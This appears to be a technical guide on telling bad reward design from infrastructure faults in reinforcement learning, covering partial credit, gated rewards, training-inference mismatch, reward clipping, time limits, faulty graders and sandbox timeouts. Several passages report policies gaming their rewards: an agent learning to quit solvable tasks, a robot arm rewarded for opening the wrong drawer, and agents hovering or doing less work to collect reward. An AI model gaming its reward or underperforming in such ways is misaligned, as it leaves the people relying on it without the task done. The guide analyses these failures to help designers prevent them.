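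Fan and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to weak credit for stopping. Their critic reads object positions from the simulator and predicts success as defined by the simulator's test, so it gives every solved scene a value near 1. A request's immediate credit is the change in this value, minus any penalties. In a solved scene, another check gets about −0.005, and declaring completion gets 1 − 1 = 0. The loss from never declaring, 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, appears only at the last request. It is multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier request, so only about a third of it reaches a decision ten requests before the end. A second term compares the returns of whole episodes, but it gives every request in an episode the same credit.

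This explanation fits the calculation above, in which stopping has the higher return. Fan and colleagues suggest training on a separate target for the decision to finish, such as "solved and declared", but they did not test it. Another of their runs suggests that the critic is not the only possible cause. It used the same returns but no critic, and after 128 rounds the policy solved 119 of the 240 test episodes but declared only 82 of those finished. That run also lacked early stopping and rewards for sub-goals, so the comparison does not isolate the critic's effect.

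Another variant learned to quit. It replaced the critic with a prediction of success from the policy's own internal state, and its credit left out the costs. Stopping without a declaration earned 0, which is better than running out of requests or making a false declaration. Between rounds 65 and 92, episodes that ran out of requests fell from 149 to 2 per round, while episodes that ended in quitting rose from 0 to 187. The agent then began to quit tasks it could have solved, and by round 128 it solved none. Nearly half of its episodes had succeeded at round 65, so trying earned much more than quitting. Two variants with the same returns that kept the original critic did not develop this behavior, which again suggests that the cause was how training assigned credit.

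### More weight on unfinished requirements

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, keep partial credit but shift it towards the requirements that attempts most often miss. They train a language-model agent on tasks that span several services, such as checking a weather forecast, moving a calendar event online and notifying volunteers. Each task has a list of criteria. If p_j is the share of attempts in a group that meet criterion j, the weight of that criterion and the reward of attempt i are

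w_j = λ + (1 − p_j)

R_i = Σ_j w_j b_ij ÷ Σ_j w_j

where b_ij is 1 if attempt i meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The constant λ is 0.01, which leaves a little weight on criteria that every attempt meets. An attempt earns 1 only by meeting all the criteria.

Suppose a task requires the agent to update a record and send a notification. In a group of eight attempts, six update the record and two send the notification, so the weights are 0.26 and 0.76. Each reward cell below gives the reward, then the advantage under GRPO:

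| What the attempt did | Attempts | Equal weights | Completion-focused weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 / 2.00 | 1 / 2.05 |
| Notification only | 1 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.75 / 1.21 |
| Record only | 5 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.25 / −0.40 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 / −2.00 | 0 / −1.24 |

With equal weights, training neither encourages nor discourages doing only the common part, while the new weights make it less likely. But the weights matter only when attempts in a group differ on more than one criterion. If every attempt updates the record and only some send the notification, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weights, so both rewards give the same advantages. Reweighting also can't help with a criterion that every attempt fails, as the paper acknowledges.

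An appendix compares training with the new weights to training with equal weights. The reweighted run started lower on the evaluation set, at about 0.63 against 0.68, but moved ahead around step 50. By step 140 it scored about 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the equal-weight run. This is encouraging, but the paper shows only smoothed curves and does not specify whether the score counts partial or complete success.

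On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that cross several applications, the finished agent averaged 72.7 out of 100 with partial credit but completed only 32.3 percent of the tasks. Small failure rates on individual requirements compound over a whole task. If an agent meets each requirement 72.7 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes a four-requirement task only 28 percent of the time.

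Fine-tuning on successful examples brought the model from 10.3 to 32.7 percent before any reinforcement learning, so the 32.3 percent is not evidence for the new reward. Across eight benchmarks, reinforcement learning added an average of 1.2 points, and *CompoWorld* credits most of the overall improvement to the fine-tuning.

### Partial credit behind a gate

Some requirements should not be open to trade. A coding agent with partial credit might pass several new tests by breaking a feature that already worked, and still come out ahead. Mehta and colleagues prevent this with a gate, a condition that sets the whole reward to zero if an attempt violates it. In their software tasks, one set of tests covers the requested change and another covers existing behaviour. The reward is

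R = share of requested-change tests passed, if every existing-behaviour test passes

R = 0 otherwise

An attempt earns 0.25 if it passes 3 of the 12 tests for the change and all 100 tests of existing behaviour, but 0 if it passes all 12 and fails one of the 100.

A gate can bring back silent groups if few attempts pass it. Before training, the model failed 83 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests, but it kept all existing behaviour intact in 84 percent of those failures. At that pass rate, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail the gate is less than one in a million. If only 10 percent passed, 43 percent of groups would earn nothing.

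Most of those failures were near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested change. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. That attempt would earn a reward of 0.88 in training but count as a failure in the evaluation.

How strongly training favours the complete solution depends on the other rewards in the group, because the method standardises rewards within each group, as GRPO does. If seven attempts earn 0.88 and one earns 1, the complete attempt has an advantage of 2.65, the same as under a pass-or-fail reward. If one of the seven instead earns 0.1, the spread of rewards grows and the complete attempt's advantage falls to 0.75. The six remaining near misses then have a positive advantage of 0.31, so training reinforces them too.

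Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 such software tasks and 700 command-line tasks that give partial credit but have no gate. Its rate of complete success rose on all six benchmarks, for example from 31.0 to 43.4 percent on DeepSWE and from 67.4 to 82.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A training reward looser than the evaluation can therefore improve the strict score considerably. But the paper compares the trained model only with the untrained one, so it does not show how much the gate or the partial credit contributed.

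### A reward that accepts the wrong drawer

A learned reward can be too lenient even when it isn't designed to give partial credit, because it may give similar scores to outcomes that the evaluation treats differently. Luo and colleagues trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against the instruction. Before training, Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and attempts that opened the wrong drawer an average of 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32.

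They compared it with the simulator's own signal for completing the task. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

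Robometer looked satisfactory on the success curve alone, and its general accuracy also looked good. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85 percent of the time, but this fell to 54 percent when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

The difference also appeared on a physical arm, in 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3 percent before training to 24.2 percent with Robometer and 10.0 percent with the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the completion signal.

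The completion signal is the better choice where a simulator can provide it and the starting policy succeeds often enough to learn from it. For the corrected images in the table, the simulator returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place and rendered the scene again before Robometer scored it. This removed the reward for opening the wrong drawer. A simpler gate, which gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object had moved, did not work on this task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Designers should therefore test a proposed gate on successful attempts as well as failures.

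### A stricter criterion or harder scenarios

A policy can also score lower in evaluation because the test situations are harder, even if success is defined the same way. Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025), in *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, used PPO to train a policy to steer an underwater vehicle past about ten obstacles. In both training and testing, success meant reaching the exit without a collision. The policy succeeded in about 74 percent of training episodes on average but in only 55 of 100 test episodes.

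Mari and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. One is that 100 episodes is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the true success rate were 74 percent, a result of 55 percent would be more than four standard deviations too low. They also note that the training average includes early episodes, when the policy was still exploring, but those episodes should have lowered the average, which makes the gap harder to explain.

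Two of their other suggestions are more plausible. Some test layouts may have been harder than the typical training layout, and the test used a fixed, deterministic policy, whereas PPO samples its actions during training. Running the fixed policy on new layouts drawn the same way as the training layouts would help separate these explanations. A success rate near 74 percent would suggest that the test layouts were harder, and one near 55 percent would suggest that the switch from sampled to deterministic actions was responsible. A stricter reward would address neither problem directly.

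When both the criterion and the scenarios differ, the designer can score the same episodes by both criteria and then repeat this on each set of scenarios. The robot agent's results from Fan and colleagues allow this comparison, because they report both measures for the original tasks and for versions with changed objects, layouts or instructions:

| Test scenarios | Episodes | Simulator's test | Strict success | Difference |
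|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, held-out starts | 240 | 73.8% | 67.5% | 6.3 |
| LIBERO-Plus variations | 700 | 66.1% | 59.0% | 7.1 |
| LIBERO-PRO variations, all four suites | 800 | 68.6% | 58.9% | 9.7 |
| LIBERO-MAX, changes during the episode | 80 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 11.2 |

Scores in the same row differ because of the stricter criterion, provided that the grader does not reject correct work, and scores in the same column differ because of the scenarios. On LIBERO-PRO, the changed scenarios lowered the agent's score by 5.2 points on the simulator's test, and missing declarations lowered it by another 9.7. More varied training scenes might recover some of the first loss, while reducing the second would require better training of the decision to stop. The two losses can also interact, since the agent failed to declare a larger share of its solved episodes in all three sets of changed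 scenarios than in the original ones.

### Choosing the training reward

To choose between a strict reward and partial credit, the designer can start by running the untrained policy a few times on each task and scoring each attempt both for complete success and requirement by requirement. If the rate of complete success is between 20 and 80 percent on most tasks, the designer can train on the strict criterion directly, because fewer than one in five groups of eight attempts will receive identical rewards and so provide no learning signal. At 5 percent or below, at least two-thirds of the groups provide no signal, and partial credit is usually worth its risks.

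Partial credit works best for steps that a policy cannot complete without getting closer to the goal, such as passing a test of the requested feature. Correct formatting doesn't qualify, because a policy can format a wrong answer correctly. Comparing the rewards for the most common incomplete attempt and a complete one also helps. If the incomplete attempt already earns 0.9, even a small penalty or risk from continuing can make stopping there the better choice.

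A gate suits requirements that no amount of other progress should outweigh, such as keeping existing features intact. It works poorly for a requirement that almost no early attempt meets, because it recreates the all-or-nothing reward. Such a requirement can start as one of several criteria and become a gate once a reasonable share of attempts meet it.

Making training stricter as the policy improves is a simple curriculum. A curriculum can also order the tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained on the software tasks first because the model passed slightly more of them at the start. Starting episodes partway through a task is riskier. When Fan and colleagues took starting points from the middle of successful demonstrations, all of them came after the robot had grasped the object. The policy learned only to put down objects it was already holding, so they returned to starting every episode from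 the beginning.

Whatever the reward, the designer should log the strict score at every checkpoint, along with how the episodes ended. In Fan and colleagues' late training, strict success fell by 16 points while success on the simulator's test held steady at 65 percent, so a log of the simulator's test alone would have missed the decline. Counts of false declarations, missing declarations and exhausted budgets show which kind of failure is becoming more common. With 80 evaluation episodes, the 95 percent margin of error on a score near 50 percent is about 11 points either way, so a decline over several checkpoints is much better evidence of a real drop than a single low score.

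## Infrastructure faults that look like a bad reward

A success curve can stay flat, or rise and then collapse, even when the reward is sound. The fault may be in the engine that generates the attempts, the precision of the arithmetic, the code that carries rewards to the learner, or the grader. Rewriting the reward fixes none of these, and the extra change makes the original fault harder to find.

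### Two engines with the same weights

Language-model training usually pairs a sampling engine such as vLLM, which generates the answers, with a training engine, which recomputes each token's probability and updates the weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the training-inference mismatch at each token as

δₜ = log p_train(aₜ | sₜ) − log p_sample(aₜ | sₜ)

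where aₜ is the token and sₜ the text before it. If the sampling engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine gives it 0.52, δ is about 0.04. In training runs on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the average difference was small, but the largest in a batch could come close to 1, which means that one probability was about 2.7 times the other.

The differences come from rounding. Most engines store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The two engines run different code that adds in different orders, and the small errors pass through dozens of layers. In one answer from the model Qwen3-8B, the sampling engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine's most likely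 continuation was a colon and a line break.

PPO's clipping does not correct the mismatch between the two engines. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) explains that both probabilities in the clipped ratio often come from the training engine, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 however much the two engines' probabilities differ.

The study that measured δ also tested how much damage the mismatch does. It introduced VeXact, a sampling engine that runs the same model code as the training engine and fixes the order of additions, so its δ is exactly zero. The training runs were compared in pairs that differed only in the sampling engine. The first pair used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method without clipping, on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The other pairs used GRPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model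 and took the old probability in the clipped ratio from either the training engine or the sampling engine's own records.

| Training run | Sampling engine | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, REINFORCE | vLLM | Falls from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 |
| 30 billion parameters, REINFORCE | VeXact | Reaches 0.753 |
| 1.7 billion, GRPO, recomputed probabilities | vLLM | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovers, then drops to nearly zero |
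| 1.7 billion, GRPO, recorded probabilities | vLLM | Falls to about 0.4 |
| 1.7 billion, GRPO | VeXact | Stays around 0.93 |

On competition problems outside the training data, the larger model's score fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and reached 0.534 with VeXact. The reward was the same in both runs, so anyone who saw only the vLLM curve could easily have blamed the reward by mistake. The GRPO result held with two more random seeds, a second data set and a Llama model. The result for the larger model comes from one run per engine, and all the tasks were mathematical.

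The warning signs differed between the runs. Under REINFORCE, the loss and gradient size became erratic as the reward fell. Under GRPO with recomputed probabilities, two common estimates of how far the policy has moved stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Both estimates compare the training engine's new probabilities with its own old ones, so they don't measure the gap between the engines.

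Using the sampling engine's recorded probabilities reveals the gap between its probabilities and the training engine's, but does not close it. An update can raise a token's probability as computed by the training engine without raising it equally in the sampling engine. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

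The direct check is to save the sampling engine's log-probability for every token, recompute it with the training engine before any update, and log the average and largest absolute δ, since the average alone can hide a few very large differences.

### Precision faults that stopped learning

A mismatch between the sampling and training engines can also keep the reward from rising at all. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports this problem in training a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters. When the developers plotted each token's probability in one engine against its probability in the other, the correlation was about 0.9 instead of 1.

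The developers then compared the engines layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the output head, the last layer, which produces the logits. Rounding errors are bigger for larger values. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit near 20 can shift it by 0.06 and change the token's odds by about 6 percent. When they computed the output head in FP32, a 32-bit format, the correlation rose to about 0.99 and the reward began to increase. Their smaller models of a conventional design had not shown the fault, so a trial run on one of those would have missed it.

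The same report describes a precision fault in the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The common optimiser Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a measure of its typical size plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. For a steady gradient g, the step is proportional to

g ÷ (g + ε)

Most gradients in the MiniMax model were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, while a widely used default for ε is 10⁻⁸. With that default, a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ produces a step about a millionth of the normal size. The developers chose an ε of 10⁻¹⁵, which makes the step for the same gradient about 91 percent of the normal size. When this fault occurs, the curve is flat and the weights barely move, even though the advantages are healthy and varied. Engineers can check for it by comparing typical gradient sizes with ε and logging how much the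 weights change in each update.

### Competing explanations of the mismatch

Researchers agree that the two engines produce different results, but they attribute the mismatch to different causes. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes it to numerical precision. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for the digits of a number, which makes its rounding steps eight times finer. The paper reports that switching to FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch and makes training more stable.

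Experiments by Ke and colleagues suggest that agreement between the training and sampling engines matters more than precision. The researchers ran each engine in two modes. In compiled mode, the software merges several operations and keeps the intermediate results in 32 bits. In eager mode, it runs the operations separately and rounds to BF16 after each one. Training was stable when both engines used the same mode and collapsed when they used different ones. With the training engine in eager mode, switching the sampling engine from compiled to eager prevented the collapse, even though eager mode rounds more often.

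They then matched the rounding only in the step that encodes token positions. This prevented the collapse in all four models they tested and added at most about 2 percent to the training computation. Yet in the three models where they measured its effect at fixed weights, it reduced the average mismatch by only 22, 9 and 3 percent. A small average mismatch at the start is therefore weak evidence that a run is safe, since a change that reduced it by only 3 percent was enough to prevent collapse.

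In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the mismatch as an optimisation problem. In their runs on Qwen3-4B, the mismatch and the noise in the gradient grew together, and accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps. When they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth of its original value, the mismatch stayed low. Starting with a rate that low would waste time in the early, stable phase, so they looked for a signal to trigger the reduction.

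The timing of the learning rate schedule depends on the length of the answers. Around step 100, the average answer quickly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Under the paper's assumptions, the mismatch can distort the gradient by an amount that grows at most with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals, each about 1.8 times as long as the time before the surge, until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilised training and improved the best validation scores on both models tested.

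Smaller updates are a useful remedy, but their success is weak evidence about the cause because they can stabilize a run whatever made it unstable. The VeXact experiment isolates the cause better because it removed only the mismatch, and the collapse disappeared. Both accounts can be right if rounding creates the initial mismatch and large, noisy updates then increase it.

In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the differences between the engines' logits stayed close to zero in a conventional model, as expected from rounding, but a mixture-of-experts model also produced rare, very large differences. A tiny numerical error can change which sub-networks process a token, and that change then affects every later layer. In *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the mismatch stayed stable in the conventional model but kept growing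 in the mixture-of-experts model, even when both engines used BF16. For mixture-of-experts models, it makes sense to log how often the engines send a token to the same sub-networks.

Many training systems correct for the mismatch by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the training engine's probability to the sampling engine's. They usually cap this ratio to keep rare large values from dominating. Yu and colleagues show that the ratio is

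k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where p is the training engine's probability for the token and ε is now the difference between the engines' log-odds. Suppose the odds differ by a factor of three, so that e^ε = 3. For a token with p = 0.5, the ratio is 2. For one with p = 0.99, it is only 1.02, although the engines disagree just as much. A fixed cap therefore acts mainly on uncertain tokens. Yu and colleagues make the cap tighter as p rises, and their correction had the highest average score among the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

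Such corrections have a mixed record. Qiu and colleagues found that sampling in an 8-bit format lowered a conventional model's accuracy, and that a cap of 2 restored it to roughly the 16-bit result. Zhang and colleagues found that most corrections only delayed the collapse. In the VeXact study, the most effective correction combined a cap on single tokens with a rule that rejected whole answers on which the engines disagreed too much. Its results closely tracked those of the run with no mismatch.

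### Clipping that erases a bonus

Training code sometimes changes a reward before the learner receives it. The best-known case is the deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 program that learnt to play many Atari games with one set of settings. Because scores differ enormously between games, DQN clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes the effect on Ms. Pac-Man, in which eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points. After clipping, a ghost was worth 1, the same as a pellet, and the agent pursued ghosts no more than pellets.

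For the delivery robot, clipping can turn a reward that favours finishing into one that favours waiting:

| Outcome | Intended reward | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100 | 1 |
| Fall | −20 | −1 |
| Average for crossing with 30 percent success | 16 | −0.4 |
| Hovering at the door forever for 0.1 per step, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 10 |

After clipping, a robot with this success rate gets more reward on average by staying at the kerb, which earns zero, than by attempting the delivery. A robot that reaches the door earns ten times as much by hovering as by delivering. Two signs of clipping are that raising the bonus from 100 to 1,000 has no effect and that the largest reward the learner receives is exactly 1. The designer can check directly by sending a scripted successful episode through the whole training program and comparing the reward that reaches the learner with the intended one.

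Clipping limits the size of rewards, and removing it can also stop learning. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents to each play 57 Atari games. Without adaptive rescaling, the median score was at most about 60 percent of the human level with clipped rewards and close to zero with unclipped rewards. Pop-Art, a method from van Hasselt and colleagues, rescales the learner's targets as their typical size changes. It raised the median to 110 percent with clipped rewards and 101 percent with unclipped rewards. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that later Atari agents mostly compressed large values instead of clipping them, which preserves their order.

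Unclipped rewards do not always produce a better score. In the game Time Pilot, the agent trained on unclipped rewards learnt to shoot a valuable mothership and move on quickly, while the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at everything and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to a discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents short-sighted.

### Time limits treated as real endings

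A critic learns by comparing its predicted return with a target. During an episode, the target is the reward plus γ times the predicted value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping. When the robot falls or delivers the parcel, the episode ends and no more reward follows, so the target is the final reward alone. The fault occurs when the simulator stops an episode only because it reached a step limit, and the code treats this as a real ending.

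Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step, could walk forever, and has a γ of 0.99, so the true value of its state is 100. If every step looks the same to the critic and the simulator stops each episode after 100 steps, one target in a hundred leaves out the future. The value then settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives about 50. In this example, the fault has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to 0.98. A reward 100 steps away keeps 13 percent of its value instead of 37 percent, so a distant goal can seem not worth the effort.

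Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect in a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move cost 1, and the simulator stopped episodes after three steps. An agent that treated the limit as an ending always headed for the nearest goal, while one that continued to bootstrap at the limit headed for the more valuable goal. In such a grid, an agent one step from the smaller goal and five steps from the larger can earn 19 by going to the smaller or, with γ at 0.99, about 43 by going to the larger.

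The correction also worked on a simulated one-legged robot. Trained on episodes of only a few hundred steps, the robot learnt to hop for at least a million. Reda and colleagues also found clear improvements on several walking tasks, especially those where episodes often reach the time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the distinction between real endings and time limits as standard off-policy practice.

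When a time limit is a real deadline, reaching it should count as the end of the episode. The policy then needs to observe how much time remains, because the same position leads to less future reward near the deadline. Without this information or discounting, the one-legged robot trained with PPO learnt to stay in place and collect its survival bonus. A robot that observed the remaining time learnt to hop forward under the same reward, so the missing observation caused a failure that looked like the result of a badly designed bonus.

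With either fault, the curve typically rises normally, then levels off once the policy is good enough to reach the time limit often. Printing the critic's target for the last step of an episode that ran out of time is a direct check. Correcting the code can also reveal a real flaw in the reward, because a completion bonus that is larger than the return from hovering until the time limit may still be smaller than the return from hovering forever.

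### Graders that reject correct work

A grader that misses successes lowers the average reward for trying. A robot that gets 10 for a delivery and −10 for a fall, and succeeds in 60 percent of its crossings, averages 2 per crossing. If the grader records a third of the deliveries as 0, the average drops to 0, the same as the reward for waiting.

Fan and colleagues found a faulty grader in LIBERO, the set of simulated robot tasks on which they tested their agent. In one task, the test for correct placement is off by 3.5 millimetres and rejects objects that lie flat in the right place. Every model they tested scored 0 out of 6. One model's zero would be weak evidence of a faulty test, because their final model solved 23 of the 54 episodes in the group's nine other tasks, and at that rate it would fail six times in a row about 4 percent of the time. It is stronger evidence that every model scored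 zero, and the direct check is to place the object correctly with a script and run the test.

The fault lowers the maximum score on the 240 test episodes by only 2.5 points, but it could do more harm in training. Fan and colleagues' returns penalise false declarations. If training applied the faulty test to this task, an agent that placed the object correctly and said so would receive the lowest return, and one that gave up would receive a higher one.

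OpenAI found faults on a larger scale in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repair problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4 percent of them had serious flaws in the tests or the task description, including tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if all the other problems were sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark would be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later reported a similar audit of that benchmark.

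A policy trained with a faulty grader behaves as it would if the designer had deliberately written the reward that way, so its behavior cannot show whether the fault is in the grader's code or in the reward design. Comparing the grader with the written requirement usually reveals which it is. If the test reports a failure when a bowl is where the instructions say it should be, the test needs repair. If the test follows the instructions and the designer still dislikes the result, the designer needs to change the reward.

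Some cases fall between an infrastructure fault and a bad reward. A hidden test might work as written but require a function name that the task description never mentions. Reward clipping can also belong to either category, since it was a deliberate choice in DQN but may be an overlooked default in code copied from DQN.

### Timeouts and other noise

Coding agents work in a sandbox, an isolated computer with limits on time and memory. If the sandbox runs out of either, many graders record a failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same model under six resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Scores under the tightest and loosest limits differed by 6 percentage points, and the infrastructure error rate was 5.8 percent under the tightest. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in what the agent could do, since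 more memory lets it use methods that would otherwise fail.

These errors were measured in evaluation, but in training they also enter the updates. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group are correct, but one times out and is scored as wrong. Every advantage should be zero, but the timed-out attempt gets −2.65, and training makes a correct solution less likely.

Timeouts can also teach an agent to do less work, because careful work takes longer. Suppose a thorough attempt solves a task 70 percent of the time if it finishes, but the sandbox cuts off 30 percent of such attempts. A quick patch works 50 percent of the time if it finishes, and only 2 percent of such attempts time out. If timeouts score zero, both earn an average reward of 0.49, and the quick patch earns more if the sandbox slows down further. One sign of this fault is a success rate that changes with machine load. An engineer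 can check for it by recording why each attempt ended and rerunning the timed-out ones with generous limits. Excluding infrastructure errors from the group, instead of scoring them as zero, prevents the false penalty but cannot recover the lost attempts.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. A benchmark can therefore be good enough for comparing agents and still be a poor source of training rewards, because a task that wrongly fails every agent gives them nothing to learn from, even though it doesn't change their ranking. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers ran the tasks with ample resources to find limits that would not affect the results, which reduced timeouts and errors.

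Scores also vary when nothing is wrong with the infrastructure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one attempt per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was used. A 3-point drop after a change of sandbox could therefore be chance, so it makes sense to repeat both runs before looking for a fault.

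## Testing whether the reward or the infrastructure is at fault

Seven tests help to tell a bad reward from a learner that got stuck or a fault in the infrastructure. In rough order of cost, the designer can:

1. plot the return beside strict success and each term of the reward;
2. watch episodes;
3. run an idle policy and a scripted solution through the real pipeline;
4. train on a trivially easy task;
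5. train with a reward that already works elsewhere;
6. keep the reward and change the learner;
7. repeat the run with new random seeds.

### Tests that need no training

If the return rises while strict success stays flat, the optimiser is changing the policy, but the reward may favour something other than finishing the task, or the grader may miss finished work. If success rises while the return stays flat, some reward is probably not reaching the learner. If neither changes, the plot rules out very few causes.

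Return alone can be misleading. In *FARL*, Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used TD3 and the task's standard reward to train a simulated hand to carry an object to a target. Between 1 million and 5 million steps, the average return improved from −9.95 to −7.82, but no test episode at either point met the success criterion.

Plotting each reward term separately also lets you check its average against the evaluation results. If 3 percent of episodes end in a delivery worth 10, the delivery term should average 0.3 per episode. A different figure means that the reward code and the evaluation recorded different outcomes.

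Watching about 20 randomly chosen episodes shows what the policy does instead of finishing. If none of the 20 ends in a delivery, the true success rate is probably below 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the robot delivers parcels but the log records them as failures, the grader is at fault. Watching the few episodes with the highest returns also helps, because they show what the reward favours most. However, watching a robot wait at the kerb does not show why it is waiting.

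Scripted policies can help show whether the reward is badly designed or is being delivered incorrectly. The designer writes one script that does nothing, one that loiters, and one that solves the task, which can be a replay of an expert's recording. Each script runs through the same simulator, grader and reward code as the learner. The designer then calculates each script's return by hand and compares it with the rewards that reach the learner after any clipping or rescaling. For a language model, the idle script can be an empty answer or a fixed refusal, and the solution can be a reference answer run through the real sandbox.

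If the logged returns differ from a correct hand calculation, the infrastructure is at fault. If they agree but idling or loitering earns a higher discounted return than the solution, the reward is at fault. If they agree and the solution earns the highest discounted return, the problem is probably in learning, or in a fault that appears only during updates, such as a training-inference mismatch.

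### Tests that need training

In a trivially easy task, the robot might start one step from the customer's door. A language model might be rewarded for using a particular word that already appears in about half its answers, so that most groups of answers contain a mix of rewards to learn from. If training fails even on a task this easy, it makes sense to check the updates and the reward code for faults before redesigning anything. Success rules out the most obvious faults, but not those that appear only in long episodes, such as a mishandled time limit.

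The designer can train with a reward that already works, ideally one with a published learning curve for the same simulator and algorithm. If that reward also fails, the new reward is unlikely to be the only problem. If it succeeds, the new reward is the more likely cause, provided that both rewards depend on the same parts of the code. For example, a walking reward given at every step can train well in a pipeline that loses every terminal bonus, so the test would miss that bug if the new reward relies on a terminal bonus.

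Training a different learner with the same reward tests whether the task can be learned from that reward at all. If the second learner succeeds, the reward cannot be the only reason the first one failed. If both fail in the same way, the reward is more likely to be at fault, but the cause could also be a faulty simulator or grader that both learners share.

Running new seeds comes last only because each one takes as much compute as the original run. Jin and colleagues trained the simulated hand three times with identical settings and got success rates of 98, 0 and 25 percent. Someone who had run only one seed could have judged the reward excellent or useless, depending on the seed. When the same reward succeeds with some seeds and fails with others, a policy can evidently learn the task from it, so the designer should look first at exploration and the learner's settings.

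### One failed run from plot to verdict

Suppose the delivery robot receives 10 for a delivery, −10 for a fall and 0.05 for each step within a metre of the door. Episodes last at most 100 steps, and γ is 0.99. After 2 million steps of PPO, the designer runs 200 test episodes. The robot delivers 6 parcels, falls 16 times and otherwise hovers at the door, for an average return of 3.4.

Hovering forever at the door is worth at most 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5, half as much as delivering at once, so the reward does not favour loitering over immediate delivery, even though the results look as if it does. The delivery and fall terms are also both zero in the log, although six deliveries should add 0.30 to the average return and 16 falls should subtract 0.80. In 20 recorded episodes, the robot hovers in 18, falls in one and delivers in one, so the grader is not missing a large number of deliveries.

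The designer then runs four scripts through the training code:

| Script | Hand calculation | Logged return |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the kerb for 100 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Fall on step 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Reach the door area on step 21 and hover until step 100 | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| Reach the door area on step 21 and deliver on step 24 | 10.20 | 0.15 |

In every row, the missing amount is exactly the reward for the last step. The code that stores experience resets the simulator at the end of an episode before it saves the final reward, so the rewards for deliveries and falls are lost. Testing only the idle script would have missed this bug, and the hovering script is off by only 0.05, which is easy to dismiss as rounding.

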